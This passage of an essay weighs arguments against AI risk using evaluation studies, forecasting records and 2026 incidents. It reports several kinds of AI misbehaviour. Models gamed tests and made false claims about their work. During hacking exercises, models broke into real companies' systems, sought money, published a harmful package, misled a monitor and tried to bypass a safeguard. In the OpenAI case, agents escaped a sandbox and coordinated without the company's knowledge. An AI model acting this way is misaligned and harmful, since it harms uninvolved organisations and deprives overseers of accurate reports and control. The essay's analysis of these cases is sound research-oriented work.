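This criticism weakens the blackmail experiment far more than the work on specification gaming. METR's tasks were ordinary programming jobs that it had tried to make hard to cheat on, and nothing in them prompted o3 to play a villain. Some later studies include the comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, a model sorts a user's email and sees a message recommending a better email assistant. The researchers measured how much more often it hid this message than an otherwise similar one recommending a better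 assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. A model that ignored advertisements would hide both equally often. Betley and colleagues' classroom examples provided the same kind of comparison in their experiment.

The actor comparison is also less comforting when the model can affect the real world. If a model in charge of real email sends a blackmail message because it is playing a part, the executive still receives it. The experiment doesn't show how often models meet situations like this outside a laboratory, or how they behave when they have an honest alternative. Summerfield and colleagues want stronger methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously. They don't think scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

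### Models that recognise a test

A contrived test has another problem if the model can recognise it as a test. In about 29% of the conversations in its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested.

In November 2026, a small experiment suggested how much this could matter. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that gives models an opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

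Fable 5.2 had the lowest average cheating rate on peralice's wider set of tasks, at about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model. This at first seemed to support sceptics of AI risk, but peralice then read some of the flagged runs more closely and found that Fable 5.2 had made false claims about what its programs did. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

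Anthropic's own tests point the same way. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in the company's analysis, awareness of being tested had shaped at least one choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its test conversations, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

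A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well because it expects someone to check its work, or it might commit blackmail because it thinks the scenario is fictional. The second possibility matters in practice because a model can also mistake reality for a test, as happened in the break-ins that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes.

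Other developers have the same difficulty. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated and much harder to monitor than earlier models, which casts doubt on its good alignment scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings. The prediction that models with better test results will behave better in ordinary use is therefore still largely untested.

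### Repairing the failures

Yann LeCun expects engineers to fix problems with AI as they arise, and some experimental evidence now supports this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, devised training methods and tried them out for up to two days.

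The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes a root. A method that made no progress on one test therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

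For each of the ten failures, the best method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' methods did better than the best of those ideas on all seven. However, the researchers had at most eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas.

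This is good evidence that developers can cheaply reduce known kinds of misbehaviour. It is also a warning, because the researchers detected cheating by agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which they excluded. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, others built training data to imitate the tests, and others hid that they had broken a rule.

In 2025, METR worried that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A drop in detected cheating could then mean either that the model cheats less or that its cheating has become harder to detect.

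Chen and his co-authors chose failures that public tests can already measure. Developers would also need to correct models on tasks where even experts can't reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. The researchers did not test their agents on such tasks, where an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed.

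## Incidents in 2026 and the dispute over what they show

In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests that their developers believed were cut off from the internet. These cases avoid one weakness of laboratory scenarios, because the companies and data were real. But nobody designed the incidents as experiments, so it is harder to tell why the models acted as they did.

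### Four cases at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Developers use the exercises to learn how dangerous a model could be if someone misused it, so they switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

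The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them with it. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the hidden text, so a model that got stuck could move on to the real internet while still under instructions to break into something.

In January, during an exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the exercise had become impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work. In the meantime, it got into a computer belonging to an uninvolved organisation and read one person's personal information.

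Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and broke into the company's systems in four runs. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.

An exercise shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It then broke into an outside system. Some time later it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

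Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful package in a public software library. It needed an email address to open an account there, and it tried to obtain a phone number to get the email address, even looking for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used what it got from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them, so the damage was probably much smaller than it could have been.

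### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

At first, Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up. Its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The models had apparently believed that everything they encountered was simulated. Six weeks later, the company concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

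Its researchers had tested whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that the systems were real. They showed separate copies of the model the results it had seen during the run, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

The researchers also reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, this time making it more obvious that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It abandoned that way of publishing the package only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

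Anthropic therefore calls the behaviour misaligned and names two faults. One is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could do harm.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to conceal what they did, coordinate with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. The one hint of reticence came when researchers interrupted the run to ask Mythos 5 about harm. It acknowledged a possible real effect in 27% of its answers when they described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise.

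The finding covers only these four cases. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model invented several people to persuade a real programmer to accept harmful code. The institute reported that when someone challenged this in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which most people would call concealment. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the report.

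### Meta and Google

Meta confirmed in early August that its Muse Spark model had also broken into another company's systems during a test. Hadas Gold (2026) reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Irregular blamed "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" as in Anthropic's cases, and that the model reportedly changed the other company's internal system.

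Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May. Here too, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Gemini stopped each time once it identified the company as real.

Google called this "mistaken identity" and didn't consider it misalignment. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) reports that Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, said the model "acted appropriately". It was appropriate for Gemini to stop, but it had already got into the companies' websites by then.

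A model that stops once might not stop the next time. In one run, Anthropic's research model recognised a real company and backed off. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within the next ten steps in only 5.5% of replays. The original run may have been lucky, though a model with many chances to stop could still be likely to do so eventually. Google may have better evidence about Gemini, but three good outcomes are weak evidence.

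### Whether the models went rogue

News reports often described these models as "going rogue", sometimes beside a company's statement that someone had misconfigured a test. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) carried one such story about Meta. In Techdirt, Glyn Moody objects that "rogue" treats software as a person, which makes for good headlines but hides important issues. The same article covers researchers' calls to slow AI development, so he isn't trying to reassure readers.

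Others emphasise human error. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, thinks the details of Google's case point to human error. Ross McKerchar had called an earlier breach by OpenAI's models "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's cases. McKerchar works for Sophos, which sells computer security, but Anthropic agrees with him on the main point. It believes that none of its four cases would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

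The misconfiguration explains how the models got out, but not what they did next. Anthropic's researchers replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, the newer Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Claude Opus 5 in all of them. The set-up was identical, so the difference must come from the models. These results don't reliably rank the models, though, because each rerun covered a single step and Opus 5 almost never held back when tested in the research model's situation.

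Human error may also explain part of the models' behaviour. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which it gave impossible tasks and rewarded for accepting failure. It released the other version, partly because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers it a mistake to have left out that training. "Human error" and "misalignment" can both correctly describe the same case, because mistakes in training are an obvious way to produce a misaligned system.

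Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, make a more philosophical objection in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). They argue that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself. Like Müller and Cannon, they count the ability to question a plan as part of general intelligence. They think language models lack this ability and merely continue whatever "plot" is already under way. They conclude that what looks like rebellion shows the limits of the models' general intelligence.

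This is close to the "too smart to be that dumb" argument, and Anthropic's experiments support part of it. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when researchers reminded it of the exercise's limits immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. The model does seem to have continued partly because it was already doing so. But the research model and Gemini did reconsider and stop, and the early Opus 4.6 tried to give up, so models are not completely unable to change course.

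It would not make AI safe either. Häggström's point that blindly pursuing a goal can be very dangerous also applies here, and Archer and Suhendra accept that AI models still pose risks.

OpenAI's case fits the human-error explanation worst. In July, the company's models escaped from a sealed test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. Techdirt quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated, as saying she had expected to find that a few agents had escaped. Instead, 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them had worked together on the attack. Even so, they were trying to cheat on the test that OpenAI had set them.

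Much of the dispute depends on what "rogue" means. A rogue trader breaks the bank's limits, often while trying to make money for the bank. Several of the models were rogue in that sense. The word can also mean turning against one's makers to pursue one's own aims, and no published evidence shows that any of the models did that.

### A tool that exceeds its instructions

The incidents support the claim that AI is a tool in one important respect, because in every case a person had told the model to break into something. Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* point out that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models would have carried out the break-ins without prompting.

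The early Opus 4.6 is the easiest case for defenders of the tool argument to explain, because a broken stop command is a familiar machine fault. Opus 4.7 was more like a contractor who demolishes the wrong house. It rarely questioned whether it had permission, but it responded to being told that it didn't. In reruns, it engaged with the real company's system about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when researchers added a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the instructions forbade it, so clearer instructions might have prevented the incident.

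Mythos 5 is much harder to describe as a tool. Nobody told it to find money or a phone number. It sought them because they would help it finish the exercise, a small example of instrumental convergence. Each of Anthropic's runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no person directing the steps. As in the laboratory tests, the model chose methods nobody had asked for but showed no goal of its own.

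### Clever excuses

The argument that an AI would be "too smart to be that dumb" fares worst in the Mythos 5 case. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It had correctly inferred what its users meant, as Steven Pinker would expect. But it then concluded that the internet it was using was fake, and when security scanners installed its package, it mistook them for a scripted part of the exercise.

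The model's intelligence may even have helped it here, since a less capable model would have been worse at inventing such explanations. The explanations misled an automated monitor that looks for reckless behaviour. When Anthropic gave the monitor a record of the run, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but it flagged about half when the model's reasoning was removed.

In July, Anthropic noticed that the newest of its three models was the only one to stop, and saw this as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better. The company's later simulations of a similar exercise don't show a steady improvement. Opus 4.6 did something severely harmful in 21% of runs, Mythos 5 in 82% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The improvement after Mythos 5 is also hard to interpret because, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026),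 Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains newer models' better behavior.

### Who noticed, and when

All of these runs ended, and no model is known to have resisted being switched off. This supports the argument that "we can unplug it", but less than it seems to, because nobody was watching when Anthropic's models broke in.

| Model | When it happened | How the run ended | When the developer found out |
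|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | January | It used up its allowance of text | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Between April and July | It lost access to the company's system, in the run studied most closely | 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Between April and July | Time ran out while it was preparing another harmful package | 24 July |
| Anthropic's research model | Between April and July | It stopped by itself | 24 July |
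| Gemini | May | It stopped by itself in all three cases | Late July |

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It halted all its hacking tests the same day and found three cases the next day. The two affected organisations that it reached had noticed nothing. The search missed the January case, which was discovered in August while Anthropic was gathering records for METR. OpenAI was also slow to notice. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had been exchanging messages without the company's knowledge before they broke into Hugging Face.

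The software library's security systems responded fastest, automatically removing Mythos 5's package within an hour. By then, 15 systems had installed it.

The off-switch argument claims that switching a system off ends the danger, and this has held up well so far. Anthropic was able to halt its tests. The argument also claims that people will notice in time, but they went weeks or months at a stretch without noticing, and the consequences were limited partly because the models were only trying to finish an exercise. Switching off Mythos 5 after an hour would also not have recovered the data it had already taken.

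Better monitoring could make the argument stronger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company generally checked only a sample of its test records, and only afterwards. It has since built monitors that block a suspicious action, end the run and alert a person. In Anthropic's tests, the monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents. The AI Security Institute's case also shows that an alarm can work, because the model triggered one when it tried to get round a restriction.

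But a model doesn't always stop trying when it is blocked. When Anthropic's researchers applied a different safeguard to Mythos 5's run, the model often tried to bypass it. Its attempts were simple, and the researchers expect that the safeguard would mostly have worked.

### Why the cases give no rate

How common the break-ins appear depends heavily on which of Anthropic's figures is used. Its July search found six among 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Its later search covered roughly 481 million records of many kinds and confirmed seven runs in total, or about one per 69 million records. In the simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs.

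None of these figures measures how often Claude models break into real systems when they get the chance. Most of the 481 million records come from situations where a break-in was unlikely or impossible. The simulation errs in the other direction, because another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The July figure is closer, but the search missed a case, and it counted runs in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it had any reason to. Three of the four incidents began when a model couldn't reach its target or couldn't find what it was looking for, so the rate would depend heavily on how many exercises go wrong in this way.

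METR (2026) reported in August that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. That is good news, but the true rate could still be above zero, and the fewer tests were scanned, the higher it could be. If an organisation checks *n* independent runs and finds no cases, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The limit is therefore about one in 100 after 300 clean runs and one in 10,000 after 30,000.

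Public databases can't fill the gap, because they mostly collect news stories. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor with at least two entries for Meta's single case. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes the case as harm to property, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. Such databases also contain only what becomes public. Google had not disclosed its cases before The Wall Street Journal approached it, because it didn't regard them as misalignment. If each company decides what counts, a company with strict standards will appear to have the worst models.

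To calculate a rate, researchers would need every developer and testing company to report on the same terms, including those that found no incidents. The reports would have to state how many runs each model made, how many had a live internet connection, how many involved a task the model couldn't complete honestly, and in how many the model entered a system outside the exercise. They would also have to state how reliably the company's search detected incidents, which it could measure by planting known cases among its records.

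Suppose a company reports 2,000 runs that were online and impossible to complete honestly, and finds 12 break-ins among them. Its search also finds 19 of 20 planted cases, or 95%. The estimated rate is then

(12 / 0.95) / 2,000 ≈ 0.63%.

That figure would apply only to hacking exercises without the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. Checking this would require a separate count of how often it happens there.

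## "Too far off" and "we have heard this before": the record of forecasts

"Too far off" is a forecast, so people can check it against events. AI has repeatedly reached milestones years before forecasters expected, which makes it hard to argue that very capable AI is too distant to be worth thinking about. Whether such AI would cause a catastrophe is a separate question, and being right about the speed of progress doesn't seem to help anyone answer it.

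### A mathematics test that was meant to last

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of new mathematics problems, because the best models had nearly mastered the older tests. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 量子位, the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might need several years to solve the hardest problems.

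Epoch added a harder section, Tier 4, to FrontierMath in July 2025. Most of its 50 problems came from professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent several weeks on a piece of research and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer can check. At launch, AI systems had together solved three of the problems. The best model scored about 5%, though *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3%. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved.

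The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a review in June 2026 found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven. Astra's score corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Even if we counted all seven removed problems as failures, the score would be about 83%.

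OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which could have given its models an advantage. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic has no such access.

Most people who say "not yet" are thinking of more ordinary tasks than research mathematics. The participant in Rethink Priorities' 2023 study who complained that Siri couldn't take down text messages was judging AI by a simple chore. OSWorld, a test of computer use, covers similar chores, such as adding page numbers to a document. The best AI system completed 24.5% of them at the end of 2024 and 72.6% a year later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. OpenAI now advertises its Astra model for filling in online forms and organising calendars, though it still scored below 75% on a newer version of OSWorld. AI still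 fails at many of these chores, but it is much better at them than it was in 2023.

Complaints like the one about Siri can go out of date quickly. In October 2025, Epoch AI published "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models", an article listed in its *AI in math*. The headline was only about the models of that time, and within 11 months AI had solved every problem in FrontierMath's hardest section.

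### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence on who foresaw this progress comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran between June and October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting near-term events, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts in four stages and discussed their reasons with each other. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts. If either group had much better arguments, the other group's forecasts should have moved towards theirs.

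The two groups hardly changed their forecasts on AI. Longterm Wiki reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

By September 2025, FRI could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four were about AI: the scores that AI would reach on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY), and whether it would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

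| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups thought this much progress was unlikely, and the superforecasters were further off. Forecasters in general had expected AI to take much longer to reach gold-medal level at the Olympiad. According to Kestin and Soares, it did so more than a decade ahead of a 2021 forecast.

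How much this favours the experts depends on how closely the four outcomes are connected. If they were independent, the probability of all four happening would be about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But a single misjudgement about language models could explain all four errors. If either all four outcomes would happen or none would, the ratio would be closer to four.

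Across all the questions that FRI could check, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. For example, the experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' was 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate in the first field but less accurate in the second.

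The results also give some support to people who expect the future to look like the present. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. They also did worse than a rule that extends the current trend. On the AI questions, though, predicting no change would have been a serious mistake.

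The superforecasters' errors about AI's progress are not good evidence that they are probably wrong about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-run questions and how likely they thought any of the long-term catastrophes were. More of the forecasts come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

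### What researchers expect

Researchers were asking experts about these dangers well before chatbots made them widely known. In 2012 and 2013, when some people already dismissed the subject as science fiction, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The experts expected superintelligence to follow high-level machine intelligence within 30 years.

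The most quoted figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Of the 2,778 who took part, 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so the researchers disagreed widely. The survey is also three years old, and some of them have presumably changed their minds.

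*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a survey that FRI now runs regularly with experts, superforecasters and the public. In its first year, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's internal model solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

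| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

We can't tell from these numbers whether experts have become more worried since 2023, because they were asked a different question this time. A disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest in charge of their future. People could also permanently lose control of AI without mass deaths.

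The median superforecaster estimate was a 70% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts' median was 62% and the public's was 35%. The superforecasters' very low 2022 estimate of extinction risk therefore doesn't show that they think AI is generally safe.

Individual researchers sometimes give far higher figures. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions two such estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Estimates like these get attention because they are high, so they are a poor guide to what researchers typically think.

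Chatbots are no better as a guide. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks they are probably repeating published surveys and other human writing. Someone who asks a chatbot may wrongly conclude that there is a consensus.

### What fast progress settles

"Too far off" addresses only the first step in the case for AI risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that companies will build very capable AI within 30 years, and a 2% chance that the other three steps would then follow. Their estimate of the risk is 0.6%. If the recent results convince them to raise the 30% to 90%, their estimate triples to 1.8%. They can still think a catastrophe very unlikely, because a mathematics score does not measure a system's goals or whether people could stop it. Similarly, FRI's experts gave an estimate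 for 2100 that was five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, but still only 10%.

Saying "too far off" no longer ends the discussion. It once let people dismiss AI risk without considering misalignment or off switches, but they now need an answer to at least one of the later steps, or a good reason to think that progress will soon slow down.

There is some evidence for slower or less even progress. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed the possibility that AI's mathematical skills would stay uneven for years, in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. Tests from later in the year fit this. First Proof (2026) reported in October that the best system solved nine of its ten research problems, all of which mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages. Success is much rarer on problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath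 Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none.

In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematics problems, 63% of them full solutions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) suggest in *On mass-produced math* that this may have been the biggest single day in the history of mathematics. But OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it released nothing on more than nine in ten of them.

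Outside mathematics, Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work. That is far from a perfect score, but OpenAI's previous model scored only 18.1%.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that AI will soon speed up its own development. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. According to Decrypt, the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But by the end of November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

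If DeepMind's October report is right, a sudden takeover through runaway self-improvement is less likely in the next year or two. Steady progress would still lead to very capable AI, but later, which would give people more time to prepare. Both the optimists and the pessimists among FRI's forecasters thought faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

### Which warnings go on the list

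"We have heard this before" depends on treating AI risk as one more item in a series of false alarms. Steven Pinker's series runs from overpopulation to black holes in particle colliders, and a reader who sees only that list has good reason to be sceptical. But people have also ignored warnings that turned out to be right, and believed reassurances that turned out to be wrong:

| | About AI | About other technologies and dangers |
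|---|---|---|
| Alarms that came to nothing | In 2019, OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the full model nine months later, and no disaster followed. | In 1968, Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. |
| Reassurances that failed | In 2016, Eric Schmidt suggested that people would notice if AI became dangerous. In 2026, companies took weeks or months to notice their models' break-ins. | In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The first reactor ran nine years later. |
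| Warnings that proved right | Safety researchers predicted that AI agents would seek resources as a step towards unrelated goals. Claude Mythos 5 went looking for money during a hacking exercise. | In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. |

Readers will probably dismiss the next warning if they read only the first row and believe it if they read only the other two. They can't calculate from these rows how often warnings come true, because these are the cases that people remember, and nobody has a complete list of warnings about every technology, including the dull ones.

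Even a complete list of past warnings would be hard to sort into false alarms and warnings that worked. Before the year 2000, experts warned that computers would fail when the date changed. Programmers spent years fixing the problem, and little went wrong, which may mean that the fixes worked or that the danger was exaggerated. Warnings about the ozone layer could have become just as hard to judge. Scientists found a hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase out the gases responsible. If governments had acted ten years earlier, there might have been no hole, and people might now cite Molina and Rowland, the chemists who first warned about the gases, as scaremongers.

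A run of false alarms is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems when the danger is rare. NASA's space shuttle had flown safely 24 times before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. At that rate, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about 70% of the time, so they were almost no evidence that the managers were right.

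NASA could at least learn from the accident. Nobody would be left after an extinction to correct the record, so anyone who looks back will find that every earlier prediction of extinction was false. They would find this whether past generations had been safe or just lucky. This doesn't make any particular prediction more likely, and distrusting people who predict doom is still a sensible rule of thumb for someone with no other evidence.

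Checking specific predictions by the people who give the warning is a better test than comparing them with Ehrlich. Epoch AI did something close to this with 421 people who had forecast AI's progress during 2025. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction, so these were mostly worried people. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were often close:

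| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (without Tier 4) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from "medium" to "high" its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did. Their forecasts are not evidence that they were crying wolf, since they underestimated hacking, revenue and weapons risk. They mainly overestimated how much the public would care.

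This is only weak evidence against "we have heard this before", because the survey covered a single year and none of these questions was about a catastrophe. The results didn't favor short timelines either, since people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the survey's questions as those who expected it later.

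## Distraction and sales pitch: experiments and records

The distraction and sales-pitch arguments are about the effects of warnings and the motives of the people who give them, so they could be right even if AI is as dangerous as the warnings suggest. Ministers might neglect deepfakes because they are preoccupied with extinction, and companies might profit from frightening people about a real danger.

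### What the distraction argument claims

Four researchers, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, responded to the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a pause. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they called it dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They said the institute had ignored harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, synthetic media was spreading rapidly, and power was concentrating in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

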